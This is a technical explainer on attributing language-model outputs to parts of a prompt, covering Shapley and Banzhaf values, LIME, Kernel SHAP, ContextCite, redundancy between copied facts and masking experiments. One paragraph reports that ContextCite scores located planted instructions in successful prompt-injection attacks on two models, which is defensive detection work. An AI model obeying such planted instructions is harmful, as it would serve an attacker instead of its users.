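In the two-sentence Harlow Bridge prompt, "Iron" in "The Iron Span opened in 1932" is predictable because sentence A also mentions the Iron Span. A crude model might link two sentences only if they contain exactly the same name. Deleting "Iron" would break that link and remove the answer, so the word would score 1. An infilling model would use sentence A to put "Iron" back, giving a score close to 0. The crude model depends on the word equally in both cases, but realistic replacement hides this dependence.

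When the prompt also contains the copy B2, an infilling model can usually predict the year in B1, and the model being explained can usually do without it. Deletion and infilling then both give the year a score near 0. After deletion, the model must have found the year in B2. But infilling would give a score near 0 even for a model that ignored B2, because the infilling model has already copied the year back into B1. A low infilling score therefore can't show that the model is able to use B2 in place of B1.

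### Conditional and interventional removal

Researchers who explain predictions from tables of data have argued over a similar choice. SHAP needs a value for every subset of features, so it must specify what happens to the absent ones. *Conditional* removal averages the model's output over data points that agree with the input on the features in S. *Interventional* removal keeps those features and draws the rest from the data as a whole, whether or not the combination makes sense:

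v_conditional(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

v_interventional(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

E is an average over the data, x is the input being explained, and X is a randomly drawn data point. Input marginalisation is a conditional method for text, because BERT supplies replacement words that fit the remaining text.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the case for interventional removal with a model that simply returns its first input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. When both are 1, the values are:

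| Features present | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

With conditional removal, taking away x₁ alone changes nothing because its value can be inferred from x₂, so the only feature the model uses scores 0, as "hot" did. The Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over every order of adding features, gives each feature 1/4, so the unused x₂ gets half the credit. With interventional removal, removing one feature at a time and the Shapley value both give x₁ a score of 1/2 and x₂ a score of 0. Janzing and colleagues argue that this is correct because a model's inputs cause its output, regardless of how those inputs are related in the outside world.

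Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same fault when they applied conditional SHAP to a model of diabetes progression. The model ignored seven of its ten features, yet all seven received non-zero scores. They warn that an audit could wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature such as sex. As an alternative, they replace absent features with the values from one fixed reference input, much like replacing words with a mask symbol or zero vector in text.

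Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) warn of the opposite error in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They trained a network to predict income from census data, then adjusted it to depend less on the entry for sex. Its predictions stayed the same for 98.5 per cent of the data, but the interventional score for sex dropped to zero. Conditional scores stayed similar because other features still carried much of the same information. An auditor who saw only the interventional score could miss a bias that remained in the predictions.

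They also object that interventional removal runs models on impossible inputs. In one experiment, 20 features normally agreed, and a data point was an outlier if the first five disagreed with the rest. A detector identified every outlier, so the correct explanation was those five features. At the lowest noise level, interventional scores failed to rank them highest in a quarter of cases, and at the highest level they failed in two-thirds. Conditional scores made far fewer errors.

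Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what would change the prediction of this bank's model. In their simulation, changing the features that interventional scores ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much more than changing those that conditional scores ranked highest. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares more about the world than about any one model, and there conditional scores recovered more of the true genes. The disagreement continues, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still says the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

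Someone who wants to know which parts of a prompt a particular model used is in the same position as the loan applicant, so deletion suits them better than realistic replacement. The objection about impossible inputs remains serious for single words and for methods that remove much of a text at once. It is weaker when a method deletes one whole retrieved passage, because the result looks like an ordinary prompt for which the search returned one passage fewer.

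## Averaging over many removals: LIME, SHAP and linear surrogates

In the two-sentence Harlow Bridge prompt, sentence A scores 1 under single-unit deletion and 0 when added to an empty prompt. Both scores are correct, because a unit's effect depends on which other units are in the prompt. Several methods therefore measure a unit's effect alongside many subsets of the other units and average the results. These methods differ mainly in how they weight the subsets.

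### The Shapley value

The best-known average comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group of players earns together among its members. For attribution, the units are the players and v(S) is what the players in S earn. Imagine adding the units to an empty prompt one at a time and recording how much v changes when unit i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write it as a sum over all subsets S that do not contain i:

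φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

There are d units and therefore d! orders. The fraction is the share of those orders in which exactly the units in S come before i. With only A and B1 there are two orders:

| Order | Change when A arrives | Change when B1 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B1 | 0 | 1 |
| B1, then A | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each sentence gets 1/2, compared with 1 under single-unit deletion, and the scores now add up to the value of the answer. But these scores divide credit between the sentences and don't predict what happens when one is removed. Removing A would lose the whole answer, even though its score is only 1/2.

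The Shapley value is the only attribution rule that satisfies all four of the following axioms, as Fulop (2024) explains in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. *Efficiency* means that the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the effect of the whole input. *Symmetry* means that two units get the same score if they have the same effect when added to any subset of the other units. The *dummy* axiom gives a score of 0 to a unit that never changes the output. *Additivity* means that if the output score is the sum of two other scores, a unit's attribution is the sum of its attributions for those two. Additivity is convenient for language models because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so an investigator can compute attributions for each token and add them up. Single-unit deletion satisfies every axiom except efficiency.

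Computing Shapley values exactly takes too many runs when the input has many units. Ten units have about 3.6 million orders and 1,024 subsets, which is manageable, but 98 sentences have far too many. One remedy is to draw orders at random. Going through a single order of d units takes d + 1 runs and measures every unit's effect once. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes this kind of sampling, which goes back to Štrumbelj and Kononenko among others, as widely used for text classifiers. *TokenShapley* (2025) instead uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which chooses a token by comparing the current case with the most similar stored ones. Adding a stored token can change that classifier's decision by only 1, 0 or −1, so computing exact Shapley values takes little computation. These values are exact for the classifier, but they are only as informative about the language model as the classifier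 is.

### The Banzhaf value

The Shapley formula gives each size of subset the same total weight. In a prompt of ten units, there is one way for a unit to arrive first and there are 126 possible sets of four units that could precede it. The single empty set counts as much as all 126 together. The Banzhaf value drops this rule and weights every subset equally:

βᵢ = (1 / 2^(d − 1)) × Σ over S of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

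This is the average output over all subsets that include the unit minus the average over all subsets that don't. Lin and colleagues list the two values and single-unit deletion as different weightings of the same outputs.

For A and B1 the Banzhaf values are again 1/2 each. The rules give different values when three sentences are necessary. Suppose the question asks when the longest bridge in the county opened, and a new sentence, C, identifies that bridge as the Harlow Bridge. All three sentences are now necessary, so v = a × b₁ × c.

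| Rule | Score of each sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Single-unit deletion | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Each of the three sentences changes the output only when the other two are present. A sentence comes last in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is a third of the total change in output. Its Banzhaf value is a quarter of that change, because only one of the four subsets of the other sentences contains both. Banzhaf values need not add up to the total change, so their sum has no fixed meaning. Every rule ranks the sentences the same way here, and the ranking is often all an investigator needs.

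### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, gets its scores from a regression. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, remove words at random many times, run the classifier on each altered text, and fit a linear model that predicts the output from the words still present:

g(S) = w₀ + the sum of wᵢ for every i in S

This is a *linear surrogate*, and its weights wᵢ are the attribution scores. LIME first draws at random how many words to keep and then which ones. It treats each distinct word as one unit, so removing a word removes it everywhere in the text. The regression minimises the squared error, but texts closer to the original count for more. Each has the weight

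π = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is its distance from the original, for instance the cosine distance, and σ is a width that the user sets.

People can't easily interpret hundreds of weights, so Ribeiro and colleagues limit the explanation to K words. They choose the words with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many to exactly 0. Then they fit an ordinary regression using only those words.

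In the Harlow Bridge prompt, the scores depend heavily on how the subsets are weighted. If all four subsets of A and B1 count equally, a linear fit gives each sentence 1/2. If each missing sentence divides a subset's weight by ten, each sentence gets 0.91. As the weight concentrates further on nearly complete prompts, the scores approach 1, the same result as single-unit deletion. LIME's width therefore determines how much subsets far from the original text affect the scores, and there is no obviously correct value for it.

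Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to expose a flaw in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94 per cent of held-out posts, but LIME attributed one prediction to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern specific to this collection, which would not help it classify posts from elsewhere.

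A linear surrogate can still describe a model poorly, even close to one input. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the surrogate's error on the sampled texts can indicate when this happens. Measuring that error requires no more runs of the model, because its outputs on those texts were already computed to fit the surrogate.

### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME and several other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of one term per feature. They proved that only Shapley values do this while satisfying three properties. The first, *local accuracy*, is another name for efficiency. *Missingness* requires a score of 0 for features absent from the original input. *Consistency* requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same in every context. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee these properties, so Lundberg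 and Lee asked which weights would make the same regression return Shapley values.

The answer is the weighting in *Kernel SHAP*. For a subset with s of the d units, it is

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of size s. With ten units, a subset containing one unit or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a subset of five has about 0.0014, a seventieth as much. Unlike LIME's weighting, this one is symmetrical. A nearly empty prompt counts as much as a nearly complete one.

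The formula divides by zero for the empty and the complete prompt, giving each an infinite weight, so the surrogate must be exactly right for both. The constant is then v(∅) and the scores must add up to v(N) − v(∅), which *Beyond Surface Alignment* writes as an explicit constraint. In the two-sentence example, only {A} and {B1} remain, each with weight 1/2 and output 0. The regression minimises ½φ_A² + ½φ_B² subject to φ_A + φ_B = 1, which gives 1/2 for both, as before.

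Lundberg and Lee explain the connection by noting that a Shapley value is a difference of averages, and that an average is itself the best least-squares estimate for a set of numbers. The particular weights follow from comparing two units, i and j. Subsets with both units or neither don't affect the gap between their scores. In the Shapley formula, v(S) for a subset with i but not j enters i's score with the factor 1/[s × C(d, s)] and j's score with the factor −1/[(d − s) × C(d, s)]. It therefore widens the gap by

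v(S) × d / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)]

When a regression's weights depend only on subset size and its scores must add up to a fixed total, the same subset widens the gap in proportion to π(S) × v(S). The Kernel SHAP weights are proportional to the factor above, and the constants make all the gaps match. Two sets of scores with the same gaps and the same total are identical.

This holds exactly when the regression includes every subset. In practice, Kernel SHAP draws a limited number of subsets, favouring those with large weights, as *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) describes. Lundberg and Lee found that estimating all the scores together took fewer model runs than sampling orders to reach similar accuracy. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats the method as one case of a general procedure in which the user picks a simple model,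 a way of altering the input and a measure of error. The regression does not determine what should replace an absent feature. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by conditional removal but, to make the calculation practical, usually assume that features are independent, which amounts to interventional removal.

### Words in a tree

The SHAP software library requires a model and a *masker*, a function that hides parts of the input. SHAP's text masker splits a string into tokens and replaces hidden ones with the tokenizer's mask symbol, or with "…" if there is none. It can also collapse a run of hidden tokens into a single symbol, so that removing "superb film" leaves "A … from start to finish". For each subset of tokens, the masker produces one altered text, with no averaging over possible replacements. SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* example converts the classifier's probabilities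 p to *logits*, log[p / (1 − p)], before scoring them.

For text, the SHAP library defaults to the *partition explainer* rather than Kernel SHAP, according to Fulop. This method arranges the tokens in a tree, with single tokens at the ends of the branches. Neighbouring tokens are joined into larger and larger groups until one group covers the whole text. The tree limits which subsets the method tries. While it examines the words inside one group, it keeps or removes each group on another branch as a whole.

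The resulting scores are *Owen values*, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to teams. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write out the rule for a tree that splits in two at every step. Suppose group T splits into T₁, which contains unit i, and T₂. Let Q be the units from other branches that are already present. Then

score(i; Q, T) = ½ × score(i; Q with T₂, T₁) + ½ × score(i; Q, T₁)

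The calculation goes down the tree, trying the neighbouring group both in and out at each split, until only i is left, and then records v(Q with i) − v(Q). For example, with six units in the teams {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}, the Owen value of unit 1 uses eight comparisons, whereas its Shapley value uses 32.

With a balanced tree, the number of runs grows with the square of the number of tokens, according to SHAP's documentation. This is still a lot for a long text, so the user limits the number of runs. Within that limit, the algorithm repeatedly splits the group with the highest total score. If it reaches the limit before it gets to single words, the words in each undivided group share that group's score equally. SHAP's *Partition explainer* says this works well for text, where it makes sense to credit a continuous stretch. But a reader could easily take the equal scores as a finding that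 the words matter equally, when they reflect a lack of measurements.

The name "Owen values" is slightly imprecise for these scores. Fulop points out that Owen's original value has only one level of teams, and that the version with nested teams is the Winter value. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* accordingly calls the output "binary Winter values", and gets ordinary Shapley values from a flat hierarchy.

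The choice of tree can change the scores even when the model and its outputs stay the same. Take the question that requires all three sentences A, B1 and C:

| Grouping | A | B1 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| no groups (Shapley value) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A with B1, C alone | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| A alone, B1 with C | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Both sides of the first split are necessary, so each gets half the credit, however many sentences it contains. A sentence alone on its side gets the whole half, while a pair shares it. C therefore gets twice as much credit as A in the second row because of the tree, not because of anything in the model. The tree makes no difference for linear models, as SHAP's documentation points out, or for models whose units interact only in pairs, since the two units in a pair share their joint effect equally under any tree.

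It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Fulop concludes from his experiments that the tree-based values stay close to Shapley values. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, argue that the usefulness of Owen values depends critically on how the groups are formed. Their work, like that of Rashid and colleagues, was mainly on images. Rashid and colleagues compared SHAP's usual tree, which cuts a picture into rectangles, with one that follows its colours and shapes. With the same budgets, their tree produced explanations that matched the outlines of objects better. Twenty people each ranked four kinds of explanation for four pictures. They put the new tree first 51 per cent of the time and the rectangles first 6 per cent of the time, but people may prefer a tidy outline whether or not the model relied on it.

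For text, researchers have tried several structures. *SCAR* (2025) uses the SHAP library with a grammatical tree of phrases to divide the score that a reward model gives a language model's response. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) groups words into sentences and sentences into paragraphs, following the structure that long documents already have. *SyntaxShap* (2024) allows only subsets that fit a tree of grammatical dependencies, and its scores no longer have to add up to the total effect. Since a grammatical tree and a tree of adjacent words can split the same sentence differently, a score from any of these methods is hard to interpret without knowing which tree was used.

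### ContextCite

ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, applies the linear surrogate to prompts, and newer context-attribution methods still measure themselves against it. It works as follows:

1. Split the documents in the prompt into sentences.
2. Make an altered prompt, or *ablation*, by keeping each sentence with a probability of one half and deleting the rest.
3. Run the model on it to find the probability p of the original response, or of one statement in that response, and convert p to its logit.
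4. Repeat this, for example 32 times, and fit a linear model to the results with LASSO.
5. Use the weight of each sentence as its attribution score.

ContextCite uses the logit because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, whereas a linear model can predict any number. Unlike LIME, it gives no extra weight to prompts that resemble the original, so the surrogate has to describe the model's behaviour across all possible removals. Each sentence is kept or removed with equal probability, independently of the others, so with enough ablations an ordinary regression would return the Banzhaf values of the logit. LASSO shrinks these values towards 0 and sets the small ones to 0.

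ContextCite used 32 ablations for the 98 sentences of the Antarctica example. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights and a constant from 32 results, but LASSO can estimate them if most of the weights are 0. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a result that the number of ablations needed grows only in proportion to k × log(d), where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is the number in the prompt. Going from 98 sentences to 980 would increase the number needed by about half if k stayed the same.

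The method therefore assumes that few sentences matter. To check this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time and counted those whose removal changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two. For summaries of news articles and answers from Wikipedia pages, this number was often small even when the prompt was long.

ContextCite also assumes that the effects of sentences roughly add up. This held in the Antarctica example, where two sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and removing both had about the same effect on the logit as the sum of their separate effects. The assumption fails when sentences depend on each other. In the two-sentence Harlow Bridge prompt, the separate effects of removing A and B1 add up to 2, but the effect of removing both is only 1. The difference is an *interaction*, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects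 do not account for. A linear model fitted with equal weights on the four subsets predicts 3/4 for the full prompt, 1/4 for either sentence alone and −1/4 for none, so every prediction is off by 1/4, though the model still identifies the right sentences. Using the logit can help, because the effects add up exactly on that scale if removing each sentence divides the odds of the answer by a fixed factor.

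### Results against single-unit deletion

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small models that are now well behind the state of the art. The cost of single-unit deletion depends on the number of sentences, which varies between the datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Average number of sentences |
|---|---|---|
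| CNN DailyMail | summarise a news article | 32.4 |
| HotpotQA | combine facts from several documents | 42.0 |
| TyDi QA | answer from a whole Wikipedia article | 165.8 |

With 32 ablations, ContextCite saves almost nothing on the average news article and about four-fifths of the runs on the average Wikipedia article.

To compare the scores, they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences together and measured how far the log-probability of each statement fell. ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or beat single-unit deletion and scores based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. Using up to 256 ablations could improve it further. No method can beat single-unit deletion when the test removes only one sentence, because deletion has already measured that exact effect. The tests that remove three or five sentences are more informative. In these, ContextCite has the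 advantage of having observed each sentence with about half of the others missing, whereas single-unit deletion never removes two at once. ContextCite's scores also predicted the effects of random removals well, as measured by the linear datamodeling score. A smaller test with Llama-3-70B, which left out some of the other methods, gave similar results.

The ContextCite paper also tests the regression with Kernel SHAP's weights in place of equal ones. ContextCite's equal weights found more influential sentences, especially with few ablations, probably because Kernel SHAP gives so much weight to prompts that are almost empty or almost complete. Removing one sentence provides information about little besides that sentence, while removing a random half of the prompt tests many at once. Exact Shapley values would have their own merits, but 32 runs are far too few to approximate them closely.

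When the units were single words instead of sentences, ContextCite still matched or beat the alternatives, but its scores predicted the effects of removals less well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that both assumptions are weaker for words, since a statement may depend on many words, and words depend on each other more than sentences do.

The scores also helped find planted text. The planted instruction had the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90 per cent of 20 handwritten attacks and 85 per cent of 22 computer-generated ones, so the paper's summary figure of more than 95 per cent holds only for the largest set. These cases favour a sparse linear model, because a successful attack lets one passage determine the response. Some of the misses came from attacks that changed the response only slightly.

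In another experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 256 ablations to find the sentences that contributed most to Llama-3-8B's answer, then asked the question again with a shortened prompt. On HotpotQA they kept the documents containing the top 2 to 16 sentences, and on Natural Questions, a set of Google queries answered from Wikipedia, they kept the top 8 to 128 sentences. The new answers were better on average, which suggests that the selected text was often enough for a good answer and that the rest had been a distraction.

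Deleting half the sentences can change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John. Attribution can also fail when part of the response follows from an earlier part. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the previous sentence, which stays in place during the test. The method may therefore not attribute the age to the source of the birth year.

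The surrogate makes predictions, so users can test it on their own prompts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues advise leaving a few ablations out of the regression and checking whether the scores predict the results of those ablations. They expect the linear model to fit poorly when many sentences contain the same information.

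## Why deleting one unit fails when another can do its work

In the three-sentence Harlow Bridge prompt, A supplies the link between the two names, and B1 and B2 each supply the date. With all three present, v(N) = 1. Removing sentences has these effects:

| Removed | What remains | v | Drop from v(N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the date twice, no link | 0 | 1 |
| B1 | the link and the date | 1 | 0 |
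| B2 | the link and the date | 1 | 0 |
| B1 and B2 | the link, no date | 0 | 1 |

Single-unit deletion gives A a score of 1 and B1 and B2 scores of 0, even though B1 scored 1 with the same wording in the two-sentence prompt. The model still needs a date, which it can get only from B1 or B2. It can't answer correctly if both are removed, but single-unit deletion never removes more than one at a time.

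### The hidden joint effect

The *hidden joint effect* of two units i and j is the interaction between them when an investigator removes both from the full input:

joint(i, j) = [v(N) − v(N without i and j)] − score(i) − score(j)

For B1 and B2, this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so the separate scores capture none of the effect. For A and B1 in the two-sentence prompt, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A positive value means the units can replace each other, at least in part, and a negative value means they depend on each other.

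The formula also gives how much i's score rises when j is deleted. For example, deleting B2 raises B1's score from 0 to 1.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko worked out the same quantity for their "1 OR 1" example. If both values are hidden and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probability that the result is 1 falls from 1 to 3/4. Hiding only one leaves the probability at 1, so the joint effect is 1/4. They write it as −1/4 because they start with both values hidden and measure what revealing them adds, and two substitutes together add less than the sum of what each adds alone.

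An irrelevant sentence also gets a score of 0. Suppose a second prompt has one sentence that gives the Harlow Bridge's opening date and two that describe its paint and its car park. The deletion scores are again 1, 0 and 0, and the four values of v behind them are the same as before, so no calculation that uses only those values can distinguish the two prompts. Removing both sentences that scored 0 makes the model lose the answer in the original prompt but not in the second. Shortening a prompt by cutting every sentence that scored 0 can therefore remove information the model needs.

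Checking every pair would expose B1 and B2, but a context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs. If the prompt contained a third copy of the date, removing any two would leave one in place, so the joint effect of every pair of copies would be 0. Finding all three copies would require removing three sentences at a time, and 98 sentences have 152,096 such groups.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes this problem more generally as *saturation*. In its example, the output of a small network is already at its maximum when two inputs are both 1, and setting either one to 0 doesn't change it, though real outputs are rarely this flat. The gradient at that point is also zero, so using plain gradients instead of removing inputs doesn't help.

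When the output probability is close to 1, the choice of output score affects how large a score each redundant copy gets. Suppose that the probability of "1932" is 0.99 with both copies, 0.98 with either one and 0.05 with neither. Deleting one copy lowers the probability by 0.01, and deleting both lowers it by 0.94. On the logit scale that ContextCite uses, the drops are about 0.7 and 7.5. The logit scale makes each copy's score noticeable, but the two scores still add up to less than a fifth of the effect of deleting both.

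### Two fires and one house

*Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that courts usually decide whether an act caused a harm by the "but for" test, under which the act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Single-unit deletion applies this test to a sentence. In the standard problem case, two fires, each large enough to burn down a house, join and burn it down. The house would have burned without either one, so neither fire passes the test. Courts in the English and American tradition nonetheless hold a person who culpably set one of two such fires responsible. Philosophers call an effect like the burning of the house *overdetermined*.

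The best-known replacement is the NESS test, which an act passes if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. The set must be enough to produce the harm with the act and not enough without it, but the set itself doesn't have to be necessary. In the notation used here, unit i passes if some subset S containing it has v(S) = 1 and v(S without i) = 0.

B1 passes the NESS test because A and B1 together yield the answer and A alone does not. B2 passes for the same reason, and A passes when paired with either of them. A sentence about the paint never passes, because no set of sentences needs it to yield the answer. The test therefore separates redundant sentences from irrelevant ones, which single-unit deletion can't do. However, an investigator may have to check a great many subsets to find one that works.

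The case is harder if one fire burns the house down a few minutes before the other arrives. Only the earlier fire caused the loss, both in most people's judgment and in law. The NESS test can give the same result, because no house is left to burn when the later fire arrives. This is called *pre-emption*, and deciding such a case requires knowing the order of events. The values of v contain no comparable information. If a model takes the year from B1 and never uses B2, B2 still passes the test, because A and B2 would have been enough.

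Another reply, in the commentary to the American Model Penal Code, keeps the "but for" test and describes the harm in more detail. Without the defendant's fire, the house probably would not have burned at that moment and in just that way, so the fire counts as a cause. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a description detailed enough to deal with every counterexample seems to make everything a cause of everything else. Using the log-probability of a model's exact answer in place of right or wrong is a similar approach with a similar problem, because deleting a comma may change the log-probability slightly, just as deleting B1 may.

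Researchers who study the inside of language models also use the "but for" test when they switch off a neuron or an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) and measure the change in the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that this test systematically misses redundant causes. If each of two neurons can push a third close to its maximum on its own, switching off either one has little effect, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that neither matters.

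Pre-emption also occurs inside models. Some attention heads act as backups that take over when another head is turned off. Mueller writes that ordinary tests would find the main head and miss its backup, but this holds only if the backup compensates for just part of the loss. If it compensated fully, turning off the main head would leave the output unchanged, and the tests would miss both heads.

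The obvious remedy is to switch off groups of components. There are too many groups to try them all, so Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a group one component at a time. This search works poorly for exact copies, because removing B1 alone changes nothing and so gives no reason to remove B2 as well. Mueller also suggests activating a component where it is normally inactive to see whether the behaviour appears, which works better for exact copies. The equivalent for text is to add B1 to a prompt that has A but no date, which changes the output from 0 to 1.

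Mueller argues that the causes this method misses may not be random, since models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The results would then leave out those kinds, which makes the omissions harder to accept in exchange for a method that takes little compute. Even if effects in neural networks come in degrees and are seldom exactly zero, researchers usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold, so they still miss the small ones.

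Mueller also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown components of a large language model acting as full substitutes for one another at the same time. More often, each component adds a measurable amount of its own. This limits the argument about components, but it applies less to prompts, where two sentences can give the same date and either may be enough for the model.

### Removing the least important words

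Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when someone treats low-scoring words as unimportant in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. Their procedure, *input reduction*, repeatedly deletes the least important word and rescores the rest for as long as the prediction stays the same. They defined importance by deleting one word at a time, but estimated it from gradients, which picked the same words for removal with far less computation. To find the shortest possible text, they let the search choose among several low-scoring words at each step.

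One question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", and the accompanying paragraph contained the answer, his Colorado Springs experiments. When the question was cut to the single word "did", the model still gave that answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Questions in this reading task shrank to an average of 2.3 words. In a task about pairs of sentences, one sentence stayed whole and the other shrank to an average of 1.5 words. People could not make sense of the shortened text, and they scored 32 out of 100 on the reading task with the reduced questions, compared with 81 with the originals.

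The scores also changed as words were removed. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after only the lowest-scoring word was removed. The joint effect describes this kind of change, since a word's score rises when a substitute is removed and falls when a word it depends on is removed.

Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence rather than redundancy, meaning that models stay confident on inputs that no longer make sense. One question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph named practice sites for both teams. The procedure removed "Broncos" first. No other word in the question identified the team, so "Broncos" was not redundant. The model simply didn't need it to settle on an answer. A low score for "Broncos" is therefore accurate, because the model relied little on a word it should have used. When the researchers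 trained the models to be less certain about reduced inputs, reading questions shrank only to 5.0 words on average, and accuracy on normal questions hardly changed.

These networks are long obsolete, but the result still matters for interpreting a score near 0. Such a score can occur either because the word has a substitute or because the model is not using something it should.

### How often documents repeat a fact

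Long reports often repeat facts. A sentence may restate a figure from a chart, and the summary may give it again. *One Fact, Many Places*, from October 2026, measured how common this is and how it affects attribution. One of its questions is what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark lists a chart on page 7 as the source of the answer, 92 per cent. The figure also appears in the text of page 7 and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

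The researchers call the location that a benchmark lists the *gold* region. They counted another passage as a strict copy only if it established the same fact by itself, with the same value, so "about a third" is not a strict copy of "33 per cent". Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the labelling under a written protocol, and two people independently checked 60 questions without seeing its labels.

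The main sample came from MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of questions about long PDFs. In this sample, 30 of 154 questions (19.5 per cent) had a strict copy outside the gold region. An earlier pilot sample gave 43 per cent, and the researchers could not fully explain the difference. Claude's errors seem to have been mostly missed copies. Both reviewers found copies in 2 of the 15 questions from this benchmark that Claude had marked as free of them, and correcting for such misses raises the estimate to between 30 and 33 per cent. Because the correction rests on only 15 questions, the evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than between a fifth and a third.

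The rate depends heavily on the kind of document. Across both samples, 14 of 26 questions about financial reports had a copy, compared with 1 of 24 about tutorials and workshops. For 16 of the 30 questions with copies in the main sample, the copy was in a different form from the original, usually a sentence that restated a chart.

Retrieval increases the repetition in a prompt because a search for relevant passages tends to return every passage that contains the answer. In MMDocRAG, a benchmark that supplies 15 candidate passages and images with each question, at least two candidates supported the same fact in 52 per cent of the questions. In 28 per cent, a candidate outside the benchmark's list of gold evidence was enough to establish a required fact.

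Copies also distort tests that don't involve removal. The researchers took 46 questions whose evidence was copied on another page and checked how often a search method's top-ranked page contained the evidence. Counting copies as correct raised the success rate of BM25, a standard keyword search, from 20 to 43 per cent, and the best image-based method's from 43 to 57 per cent.

Citation scores also changed when the researchers credited systems for facts they had supported with a copy, reversing 11 per cent of the pairwise rankings among 65 competitive systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, and a small Qwen model that the benchmark's makers had trained for the task rose from 20th to 4th. The original scoring had rewarded systems for citing every copy of a fact, while the Qwen model usually cited one or two passages. The researchers also tried to identify copies by matching strings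 and by asking two small open models, but neither method was accurate enough to replace the labels.

### Masking one copy and masking them all

The removal experiment used 157 facts, 59 of which had copies. The other 98 served as controls because a text search had found their key number or phrase only in the gold region. In the main comparison, each prompt contained six pages: the gold page, the page with the copy if there was one, and other pages from the same document. Three models read images of the pages, with grey boxes covering the removed lines. Qwen3-4B read the pages' text, with a marker in place of each removed passage.

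The percentages below are shares of the questions the model answered correctly before any masking. "All masked" means the boxes covered every known statement of the fact.

| Model | Correct answers with a copy present | Survive with gold masked | Survive with all masked | Survive the gold mask but not the full mask | Controls that survive with gold masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% | 16% |
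| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% | 11% |

For 41 to 56 per cent of the correct answers, covering the gold region made no difference, even though the answer depended on the fact in it. Single-unit deletion would give that region a score of 0. GPT-6.1 Sol, by far the strongest of the four models, lost only 2 of its 32 answers when the gold region alone was covered.

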